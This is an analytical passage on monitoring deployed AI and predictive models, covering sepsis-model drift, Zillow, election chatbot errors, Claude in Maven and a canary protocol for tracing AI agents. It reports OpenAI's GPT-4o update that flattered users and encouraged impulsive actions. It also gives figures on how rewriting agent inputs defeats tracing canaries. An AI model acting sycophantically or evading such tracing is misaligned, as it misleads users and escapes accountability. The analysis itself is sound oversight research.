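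*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth. All four had trained the new version on their own data. The table shows the range across the four, with each threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
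|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site and every threshold, but hospitals still need to check it locally. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The study didn't test whether the model saves lives.

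This was the first large independent test at several health systems, and it appeared three and a half years after the release. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

Those organizations may be the clearest known example of a model that people keep running without maintaining it. Its weaknesses had been public for four years, and a better version had been available for three. Wong and colleagues don't report why the organizations kept it, and there are innocent explanations. The old model reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four sites, so some hospitals may have tested it and found it good enough. Others may lack the staff to train and check a replacement, or may have nobody responsible for deciding whether to keep the old model.

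### How models age when nobody updates them

*AI Gone Astray* (2022) uses a public database of patient records to estimate how much drift can harm a sepsis model. The researchers couldn't follow the commercial sepsis models, so they trained imitations of them. One imitation used the same kinds of patient data as Epic's model, and its AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, which is barely better than guessing. Only some of the imitations declined.

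*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests a sepsis model trained on intensive care records from 2008 to 2010 on patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. Among 100 such patients, about 11 would have sepsis. Compared with its original performance, the model would miss one more of those 11 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. A doctor would have trouble noticing a change of that size during ordinary work on the ward.

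Models don't always become less accurate with age, though. One of the studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed followed a model that stayed accurate while the hospital around it changed. Another found that a model could keep ranking patients in the right order while its predicted probabilities became wrong. For example, patients with a predicted risk of 10% might have an actual risk of 20%. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would miss this error. A model's age is therefore a reason to check it, but a poor guide to whether it still works.

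### Programs that depend on a model without its owner's knowledge

Neglect can also start inside one company. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes "undeclared consumers", which are programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain it. For example, an engineer who needs a prediction quickly might find one in a shared log or database and build on it without telling the model's team.

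Suppose a hospital's bed-planning program reserves an intensive care bed for anyone whose sepsis score is above 6, the threshold that Michigan used for the old model. After the hospital installs the new version of the model, the program reserves the wrong number of beds. The ward alarm that relied on another vendor's risk scores had the same problem, except that here both teams work for the hospital.

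Sculley and colleagues argued that such hidden links make every change to a model, even an improvement, harder and riskier. This gives a cautious team a reason to leave an old model alone. Retiring the model is also dangerous, because the team learns who depended on it only when something breaks. They suggested restricting access to a model's output, so that anyone who wants it has to ask. They drew on engineers' experience and didn't measure how often the problem occurs. But their paper shows that responsibility can be lost between two teams even when they share an employer.

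### Zillow's home-buying model

The failure of Zillow's home-buying business suggests that divided responsibility may not be the main reason models fail, because Zillow built and used its own model and bore the losses from its mistakes. In 2018 the US property website began buying homes to resell, relying on its own forecasts of what they would sell for. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had bought homes for more than it now expected to get for them, and it reduced their stated value by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

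Zillow had no vendor to blame and no customer who could have done the monitoring instead. It also hadn't abandoned the model, which was central to a business its executives followed closely. The case is good evidence that putting everything in one organization does not prevent a costly failure. We can't tell from it whether the forecasts or the managers' decision to buy so many homes based on them did more of the damage. Departments inside one company can also blame each other, much as separate companies do.

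Zillow quickly found out that its forecasts were wrong. Each sale gave it a real price to compare with its forecast, and the losses appeared in its own accounts within months. Epic's sepsis model was in use for three years before an independent test appeared. Zillow had sole responsibility for its model, but it also had much better information about outcomes, because a house sells for a definite sum, whereas experts disagree about what counts as sepsis. One case isn't enough to tell which of these differences explains Zillow's speed.

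### Cost, skill and missing outcomes

Money matters. Black Book Research, a market research firm, asked 182 hospital leaders how much of their 2026 budgets for IT quality or safety would go to AI governance and safety (Advisory Board, 2025). The median was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. Small hospitals also have smaller budgets, so the gap in dollars is even wider. For example, at those rates a large system with a $5 million budget would spend $340,000, while a small hospital with a $200,000 budget would spend $4,600, which is less than the cost of an analyst for a month.

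Finance chiefs reported a similar situation in a 2025 survey described in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. Only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools, but 70% had some process for governing AI, up from 41% a year earlier. Hospitals therefore seem to be creating committees faster than they are funding them.

The national survey supports the same conclusion. In Chang and colleagues' breakdown by type of hospital, 65% of large hospitals and 53% of small ones monitored their models, apparently meaning all or most of them. The share was 62% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and only 38% among independent ones, which fits a shortage of money and staff. If confusion about who should monitor were the main problem, independent hospitals should do better than the others, because they have no head office that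 might be doing the work. A supporter of named owners could reply that a large system is more likely to have a central team with a clear duty to monitor, and the survey can't rule this out.

Data from for-profit hospitals suggest that buying models from outside companies doesn't necessarily lead to neglect. In 2024, 79% of for-profit hospitals used models from third-party companies, compared with 50% of nonprofit hospitals. For-profit hospitals were also less likely to have built their own models, but 81% of them monitored the models they used, compared with 56% of nonprofits. The sample included only 222 for-profit hospitals, and many such hospitals belong to large chains, so a few head-office decisions could explain the whole difference.

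Clear responsibility doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes. Measuring accuracy requires comparing predictions with what really happened, and Dolin and colleagues point out that this information is often late, expensive or unavailable. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. A hospital may never hear that a former patient had an allergic reaction in a nursing home.

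A model can look less accurate because it succeeds. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 25 of the 40 cases. The records then show sepsis in only 15 patients, so 85 alerts look false, although only 60 were. One of the studies in the review by El Arab and colleagues found that this effect can make a working model appear to be getting worse. A diligent owner who trusted the records might retrain or switch off a model that was saving lives.

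These causes also overlap with divided responsibility. The hospital often has the outcomes while the vendor has the model, so outcomes can be "missing" only because the two organizations have no arrangement to combine what they hold. The review lists staffing, contracts, incompatible systems and difficulty linking data among the practical obstacles to AI in Britain's National Health Service. More staff would help with the first, but the others depend at least partly on agreements between organizations.

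### What hospitals that build their own models can show

The most direct comparison is between hospitals that build their own models and those that buy them. A hospital that builds a model is both developer and deployer, so it can't leave the checking to a vendor. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes a *Health Affairs* study, led by Paige Nong, of 2,425 hospitals that answered a 2023 survey. Of those that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to have done both.

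The 61% and 44% figures probably exclude hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Chang and colleagues, using the same year's survey, found that 80% of hospitals had tested at least some of their models for accuracy and 73% for bias. Whether fewer than half of hospitals test for bias therefore depends on how many models a hospital must test to be counted.

Wealth is the more serious difficulty. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high profit margins and those in health systems also did more testing, and such hospitals are more likely to be able to build a model. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 80 of 100 rich hospitals build their own models, while only 20 of 100 poor ones do. Suppose also that 70% of the rich hospitals and 40% of the poor ones test their models, whether or not they built them.

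| | Rich hospitals that test | Poor hospitals that test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hospitals that build models | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64% |
| 100 hospitals that only buy them | 14 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 46% |

Hospitals that build models are 18 percentage points more likely to test models, even though building has no effect on testing. Researchers can correct for wealth by comparing hospitals with similar margins, but skill is harder to account for. Anyone who can build a prediction model can probably test one, so a hospital that builds models has the staff to test as well as a clearer duty to do it.

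The survey also doesn't show which models a hospital tested, because it asks separately where the hospital's models came from and what share of them it has tested. Many hospitals use both bought and homemade models. Such a hospital could test every bought model and none of its own, and still count in the comparison as one that builds models and tests them. Richwine and colleagues also think that "self-developed" in the 2025 survey mostly meant adapting a commercial product, for example by writing instructions for a language model, rather than building a model from scratch.

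The comparison fits the idea that undivided responsibility leads to more checking, but money and skill would explain it equally well. On present evidence, resources better explain which hospitals check their models at all, while divided responsibility better explains why a known fault can last so long, since even a hospital with plenty of analysts may assume that the vendor has dealt with it.

A fairer test would compare models within one hospital, where the same analysts, with the same budget, could check both a sepsis model the hospital bought and one it built. If they checked the hospital's own model every month but never checked the vendor's, lack of money or general skill couldn't be the reason. The researchers would still have to confirm that the vendor had given the analysts enough access to test its model, because a lack of access could also explain the neglect.

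## Who can see a failure and who can correct it

An analyst with the time and skill to test a vendor's model still needs the right records, and someone has to be able to act on the result. Supporters of developer responsibility and supporters of deployer responsibility disagreed mainly about which of the two has that information and control. The liability view also assumes that the liable company can find out what to prevent.

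### Three kinds of monitoring data

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of information about a model in use. Model integration and usage information shows which products contain the model, and which industries use them and how heavily. Application usage information comes from people's use of one product and includes their prompts, the output and their feedback. Impact and incident information covers what happened to people as a result, including near misses.

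The company that hosts a model usually has the first kind, and the company that makes the application usually has the second. Nobody collects the third automatically, so someone has to observe it directly. The table shows how this applies to the hospital example and what each party can do about a fault. It assumes that the AI company keeps the model's weights private and that the cloud company runs the model.

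| Party | Model integration and usage | Application usage | Impacts and incidents | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (AI company) | Its direct customers, and perhaps totals from the cloud company | None, unless it hosts the model itself | What customers report | Repair the model, restore an old version or withdraw a version for everyone |
| Vendor (cloud company) | Which firms call the model, which version and how often | The text passes through its computers, but it may have promised not to read it | Complaints from direct customers | Restrict or cut off a customer, and keep an old version running if the developer agrees |
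| Integrator (software firm) | Which hospitals use its product | Inputs, drafts and edits from all its hospitals, if contracts let it keep them | Complaints from hospitals | Patch the product, return to an old version while one is available, or switch the product off everywhere |
| Deployer (hospital) | Its own use | Its own summaries and edits | Patients' records and complaints | Restrict the assistant to certain tasks or switch it off locally |
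| User (doctor) | None | The drafts on the screen | Reactions among the doctor's own patients | Correct one summary |
| Patients and later carers | None | The finished summary | The harm itself | Complain |

The rows for different roles merge when one organization has several of them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In another example from Stein and colleagues, Microsoft hosts a model that the French company Mistral developed, so Mistral depends on Microsoft for much of what it knows about how that model is used.

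### The missing allergies, row by row

Suppose a nursing home gives penicillin to a former hospital patient, who has a severe reaction. The nursing home has the discharge summary, but it can't tell whether the hospital never recorded the allergy or the AI assistant left it out.

The hospital can check in a minute whether the draft left out an allergy by opening the patient's record. But it can't tell whether the allergy reached the model, because the software firm's program selects which notes to send. The software firm can check this if it kept the request. If it finds the allergy in the input but not in the draft, it still doesn't know whether the model changed that week or whether other firms' products have the same fault. The cloud company knows which version answered the request, and the AI company knows what was different about that version.

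Each of the five organizations therefore has one piece of the explanation, and they need identifiers that connect the pieces. The summary needs a number that leads to the right entry in the software firm's log, and that entry has to record the model version. Without these, all five could hand over all their records and still be unable to find the request that went wrong. Stein and colleagues call for "interconnected" monitoring for this reason, and they also want the results linked to particular remedies.

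The hospital can act first, since it can switch the assistant off the same afternoon without knowing the cause. The AI company can repair the model for every hospital, but it is likely to hear about the problem last. The software firm comes closest to having both information and control. It can compare inputs with drafts at all its hospitals, and it can copy the allergy list straight from the record without waiting for anyone else. But it may be the smallest company in the chain, and hospitals may insist that it delete their patients' notes. People who argue about whether developers or deployers should be responsible tend to overlook this firm.

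### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI describes the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI was developer, vendor and deployer, so it controlled almost everything in the table except the effects on users' lives.

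Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI decided to go ahead with the launch.

More usage data of the same kind would not have helped, because people often like being flattered and may rate sycophantic answers highly. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

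By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, didn't have to do anything to get the earlier version back.

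This is good evidence for developer responsibility where one company has all the roles. It is weaker evidence for longer chains, because a company further down might not have known about the change. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, since it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

The case also shows that an organization can have the right information and not act on it. The testers who were uneasy couldn't stop the launch. In its account, OpenAI attributes the decision to "we" without naming anyone. It later promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the measurements look good.

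### Chatbots' answers about the 2026 elections

In the second case, outsiders found the fault. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test from the firm Dewey Digital. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

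In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. The products gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

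NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed what the test had measured, saying some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface.

Other firms use the developer interface to build products on Claude. If Anthropic is right, visitors to its own website may have had better answers than the test suggests, but a newspaper that built a voting guide through the interface could have passed on the errors. Responsibility would then depend partly on whether Anthropic had told such firms which safeguards they needed to add. If the nonprofit is right, the fault was also in Anthropic's own product. Settling the question would require knowing which safeguards were active for each answer, and Anthropic is the company most likely to know.

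Anthropic had also run its own tests, using more than 600 prompts about the midterms. According to its update on election safeguards, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. These figures don't contradict the nonprofit's, because Anthropic was measuring whether the search safeguard switched on, while the nonprofit was measuring whether voters got the right answer. A model can search the web, find last year's deadline and repeat it. The October testers may also have been using different models.

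The nonprofit could only publish what it found, which it did eight days before the election. The companies could change their products, and NPR reports that Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. A voter who had relied on a wrong registration deadline in early October could do nothing by the time the findings were published.

But this kind of monitoring has a big advantage, because the testers needed no logs or permission. They asked ordinary questions and compared the answers with public facts. A similar group couldn't test the hospital's assistant this way, because the group would have no access to the patients' records.

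### Claude in the Maven system

Claude reached the US military partly through Palantir, which built it into the Maven Smart System, a platform for sorting and analyzing intelligence. Anthropic was therefore the developer, Palantir the integrator and the Pentagon the deployer.

On February 28, 2026, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played. Amodei also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

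The public still does not know whether Claude contributed to the strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

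Anthropic knew in general terms how the military used its model. In a public statement, it mentions intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But it seems to have known little about particular missions. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began a lawsuit against the government in March, describes Claude as "reportedly" the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model. Anthropic was relying on reports for information about its own product that a commercial host would have had.

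In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an unnamed senior official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If this is accurate, Anthropic was trying to learn what the deployer had done by asking the integrator, Palantir.

The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about control. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, contending that the company was interfering in how the military could use the technology. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no view of its models, and no "kill switch" for them, once the Pentagon had deployed them. Newsday adds that the company said it couldn't manipulate Claude on classified networks. Anthropic had a legal interest in making these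 claims because they undercut the case against it. In September the court upheld the blacklisting, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

A hospital would normally be glad if the AI company could spot a dangerous fault and stop it. The Pentagon treated a supplier's influence over its operations as a danger in itself. This was understandable, because an army can't let a company switch off its equipment in the middle of a battle. But a developer can't be responsible for monitoring if its customer won't let it see anything, so making the developer responsible doesn't work in deployments like this one. The deployer here has nearly all the information and control, and it is also investigating itself.

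Even a deployer that wanted to stop using a model took a long time to do so. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on BBC reporting, says the Pentagon planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but missed the date because Claude was in so many systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) says the migration was still under way in mid-September. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), though Palantir has an interest in that being true.

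These months show that a model is much harder to switch off when many systems depend on it. They don't show how quickly the Pentagon could stop using a model in an emergency, because it was replacing a supplier over a dispute rather than reacting to a fault. The dispute may also have made faults harder to fix. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*, the designation meant that Anthropic had to stop working with Palantir on military contracts. Someone who found a problem with Claude in the following months might have struggled to get the developer and the integrator to look at it together.

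### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

In the other three cases, the responsible organizations continued to exist. Character.AI ran a service for chatting with AI companions, and investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

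The company could then sell its records of users' chats. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that state officials objected. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which a court still has to approve. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

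If the sale goes through, the buyer will control the service but may not employ the people who know which safeguards failed or which warnings the company received. An owner inside Character.AI could have met every requirement for a named owner except succession.

The exception for minors protects their privacy, with good reason. But the lawsuits concern minors, so these chats may also be the best evidence of what went wrong. The buyer won't have them when it decides whether the service is safe, and someone has to preserve them for the courts. An independent custodian could keep the records for investigators without letting any company use them commercially. This would be easier to arrange before a bankruptcy, because afterwards the records are among the few valuable assets creditors can claim.

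### Published weights and retired versions

The table covers cases where the AI company keeps its weights private and the version in question is still available. If either condition is not met, the parties' ability to see or correct a failure changes.

| Situation | Information | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, run by a cloud company | The cloud company still knows which firms use the model, but the developer may not | The developer can publish a better version but can't withdraw the old one. The cloud company can cut off its own customers |
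| Published weights, run by the hospital | Usage data stay inside the hospital | The hospital decides when to change versions. Nobody outside can patch the model or switch it off |
| Retired version of a private model | Outsiders can no longer rerun the model to find the cause of a fault | Only the developer can bring the version back |

Stein and colleagues point out that many models with published weights run on large cloud services, so a host still has usage data. If firms and individuals run the models on their own hardware, there are many small hosts, and gathering information from all of them would be difficult.

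If the hospital had run its own copy of the model, the original accident wouldn't have happened, because no one could have replaced the model overnight without the hospital's help. But the hospital would have to take on the vendor's work. And if the developer later discovered that the model tends to leave out allergies, the developer wouldn't know whom to warn. A mailing list for organizations that use the model would be an easy partial remedy, but it would reach only those that sign up.

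According to Anthropic, a developer whose private model runs on a classified network can't see what happens or intervene, much as if it had published the weights.

After a company retires a model version, its customers can no longer return to that version or test it to investigate a failure. OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update in a day because it still had the earlier version. Suppose instead that the version that dropped allergies ran from November to January, the cloud company withdrew it in February, and a family doctor reported the first allergic reaction in March. The hospital could still find the affected patients by comparing its saved summaries with its records. But it couldn't test whether long notes had triggered the omissions, so it wouldn't know whether to expect the same problem from the new version.

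A developer could solve this by keeping the weights of retired versions and rerunning old cases on request. Storing weights costs far less than keeping a model available to customers. The hospital would need its contract to require this, because the developer has little to gain from helping a customer prove that an old version was faulty.

### Tracing an AI agent to an account

When an AI agent causes harm, the person who sees it may not know which organization to contact. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its evaluations. Nothing in the attack traffic showed Hugging Face that it should contact OpenAI, and the two companies identified the source only when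 they brought their investigations together.

Someone harmed by an agent can see what the agent does but not whose it is. The company that hosts the model has logs that link every request to a customer's account, but it can't tell which session caused the harm. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect what the victim sees to the host's logs. Suppose the hospital's assistant has become an agent that sends prescriptions, and it starts flooding a pharmacy with duplicates.

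1. The pharmacy reports the problem to an authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. It could be an invented reference number in the pharmacy's reply.
2. The body notes when the agent read the reply and sends the canary and a short time window to the companies that host models.
3. Each company searches its own logs for that window. It doesn't show the authorized body anyone else's conversations.
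4. If a company finds a match, it can warn the customer or suspend the account, or give the information to investigators.

Placing a code in the text an agent reads requires no register of agents, unlike the proposals to turn away agents without an owner. A random reference number is enough when the agent's operator isn't trying to hide. The researchers recovered every code they placed in conversations and in the responses of test servers. Some web programs strip or summarize a page before the model sees it, so where the code is placed matters.

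A criminal could destroy the code by rewriting everything the agent reads. For such cases, the protocol uses traits that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, the subject of a conversation or the layout of a page. A secret combination of several traits can identify a session, but a single trait such as anger can't, because many callers are angry. The table shows the results when the researchers planted five traits and counted a match if the host found at least three of them in a conversation, or at least four in the other settings.

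| Setting | Correct matches | After general rewording | After rewriting aimed at the possible traits | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An operator who knows the list of possible traits can therefore defeat this version of the protocol in most conversations. Planting more traits helps. In a test with nine traits, the host still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also has a drawback for the operator, because it removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages.

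False matches are the bigger problem for anyone who wants to punish the operator. With 1,000 other conversations in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% gives about 15 innocent accounts along with the right one. Requiring six matching traits out of nine lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about two innocent accounts, but the host then finds only 79% of the guilty ones. A large host could have many thousands of conversations in the same window, and so more false matches. The matches are therefore leads for an investigator to check, as Chocron and colleagues present them.

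The tests may overstate how well the method works. In two of the three settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognize. The false-match rate for hacking exercises is based on only 150 sessions.

The protocol doesn't work for agents that run on their operator's own hardware, so an operator can avoid it by running a model with published weights there. It also requires an honest host that keeps logs, and someone has to predict where the agent will look next. The protocol lets an outsider trace an agent past the accountability horizon, but only to the account of the host's direct customer, which may not be the organization that put the agent to work. In the pharmacy example, the search might lead to the software firm, which would then have to work out which of its hospitals was responsible.

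### Sharing data and giving a public body the combined view

Since no party has all the information about a failure, several researchers want governments to bring it together. Stein and colleagues compare this with medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration links population data to individual doctors' observations, and can add a warning to a drug or take it off the market. They suggest governments start by asking companies for a few figures, such as the number of users, usage by industry, downtime, refused requests and closed accounts.

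A lighter approach would build on a public registry of models. *AI Model Registries* (2024) argues that governments may struggle to monitor AI systems directly at this stage because they lack robust national standards, and that a registry could help public bodies and companies coordinate monitoring.

Privacy is the most serious objection to collecting more data. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) favors public monitoring but warns that government scanning of people's AI chats would restrict political freedom. Asking users for permission avoids this, but people may change what they write if they know others will read it.

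Companies also want secrecy, both from each other and from the state. Figures on usage by industry would show competitors where the unserved customers are. *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*, published by The Information, reports that some large firms have demanded new guarantees from AI companies or reduced their use of the models because they fear that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property. If such customers get the host to promise not to keep logs, the developer will see even less than the table suggests, and an investigator using canaries will have no logs to search.

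Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality, while independent monitors need both money and access. Mandatory reporting of misuse can discourage companies from looking for it, but if reporting is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can stay silent.

These objections are strongest against a central store of everyone's logs, and much of the benefit doesn't require one. In the earlier example, pooling the results of 200 hospitals made a doubling of omissions obvious. Each hospital would only have to report how many summaries it checked and how many omissions it found. At four minutes a summary, checking 100 a month takes less than seven hours. If AI companies also gave the public body the dates of their version changes, it could see whether omissions jumped after an update. None of this data would reveal a patient's notes or a company's trade secrets.

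An investigator would need actual logs only after such a jump, and then only for the summaries in question. Until then, each company would keep its own logs, with identifiers that let an investigator match them. This would cost some money and carry some risk to privacy, but far less of both than sending every record to the government.

The same arrangement would have helped less in the other cases. Nobody was counting sycophantic answers in April 2025, so there would have been no count to send. A civilian agency would not receive logs from a classified network, and monitoring there would need investigators with security clearance who don't report to the commanders they investigate. Outside testers can already check a model's facts about elections without logs. Pooled counts work best for failures that people already know how to recognize, such as a missing allergy.

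Existing reporting duties provide some of this information, but mostly about serious incidents. An omission that a doctor notices in time might never be reported, although a hundred such omissions would be a useful warning. The design of a better system is also unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the unsolved problems in managing frontier risks and who is best placed to address them, but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the project manageable.

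A public body with the combined view would also need the power to act on what it sees. It could at least warn every hospital at once about all the products built on one model, which no party in the table can do. If it could only monitor, the companies might leave the checking to it, and no one would be better able to fix the fault.

Stein and Dunlop also want large AI companies and high-stakes deployers to make a senior employee, with a dedicated team, accountable for managing risks after launch and for sharing what the organization learns. Investigators and other companies would then know whom to call. But seniority alone doesn't give that person the information callers need. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't know what Claude had done in Maven.

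## Does naming an accountable person change what organizations do?

Naming an owner could improve monitoring because everyone then knows whose job it is, or because the owner fears punishment for neglecting it. It could also change nothing but the paperwork. Most of the evidence comes from British finance, where the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to name accountable executives since 2016. None of it compares AI deployments that have a named owner with similar ones that don't.

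### What surveys of British finance found

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) draws on regulatory data, interviews, a survey of PRA supervisors and a survey of banks and insurers. Of the 117 senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had changed behavior in the industry for the better, as did 96% of the 119 firms.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the senior managers were judging people like themselves. The question was also about the industry in general, so nobody had to name a decision they had made differently. The PRA warns that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates is hard to interpret. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 firms, but a larger sample would still have recorded only opinions.

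Ordinary bank employees have less reason to praise the regime. Every year the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks them whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The PRA reports that the share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The regime could have caused this rise, but the survey also reached a wider group of employees over time, and the PRA gives no comparison with firms outside the regime.

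The PRA also looked at pay. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut the bonus of someone responsible. But the rules on adjusting bonuses were older than the regime, and the PRA couldn't confirm that the regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent. Some firms described practical improvements, such as better handovers between senior staff, which would help an AI deployment continue after its first owner leaves.

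Other evaluations have similar weaknesses. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* relied on interviews, and the FCA didn't check the answers against documents, according to Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report*. UK Finance, a trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that UK Finance found more caution at the top but less evidence of change among other staff. That is a concern for AI because those staff would do most of the checking. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the regime's aim as improving banking culture. Culture is hard to measure, which may be why evaluators have mostly asked people for their views.

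### Why a fair comparison is difficult

A better test would compare similar firms when only some of them had to name accountable people. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) describes a study that used a rule change, the UK's removal of its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, to examine how incentive pay affects a bank's risk and value. That study can't show what naming an accountable person adds, but the same method could be used to test it.

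The Senior Managers Regime covered banks from March 2016, insurers from December 2018 and most other financial firms from December 2019, so researchers could compare firms covered early with those covered later. Insurers would make a poor comparison, because similar rules already applied to their senior managers before December 2018. The last group came under the regime three months before the pandemic disrupted business, so the regime's effects on those firms would be hard to separate from the pandemic's.

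Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports. The Act also tightened the rules on auditing and internal controls, so here too a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of personal certification. Even a clear result would transfer poorly to AI, because executives certify figures in a standard format that outside auditors examine, and deployed AI has no equivalent set of accounts.

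### How often regulators punish senior managers

If fear of punishment makes managers careful, it matters how often regulators punish anyone. Consultants and lawyers have obtained some of the FCA's figures through freedom of information requests. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* covers the early years, Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* gives a count for 2022, and Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* covers later years.

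| Period | FCA investigations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to September 2020 | 34 opened under the regime. Of these, 11 closed without action and one led to a fine | MoneyAge |
| April 27, 2022 | 47 open into senior managers | Macfarlanes |
| 2023 | 11 opened into senior managers | Ashurst |
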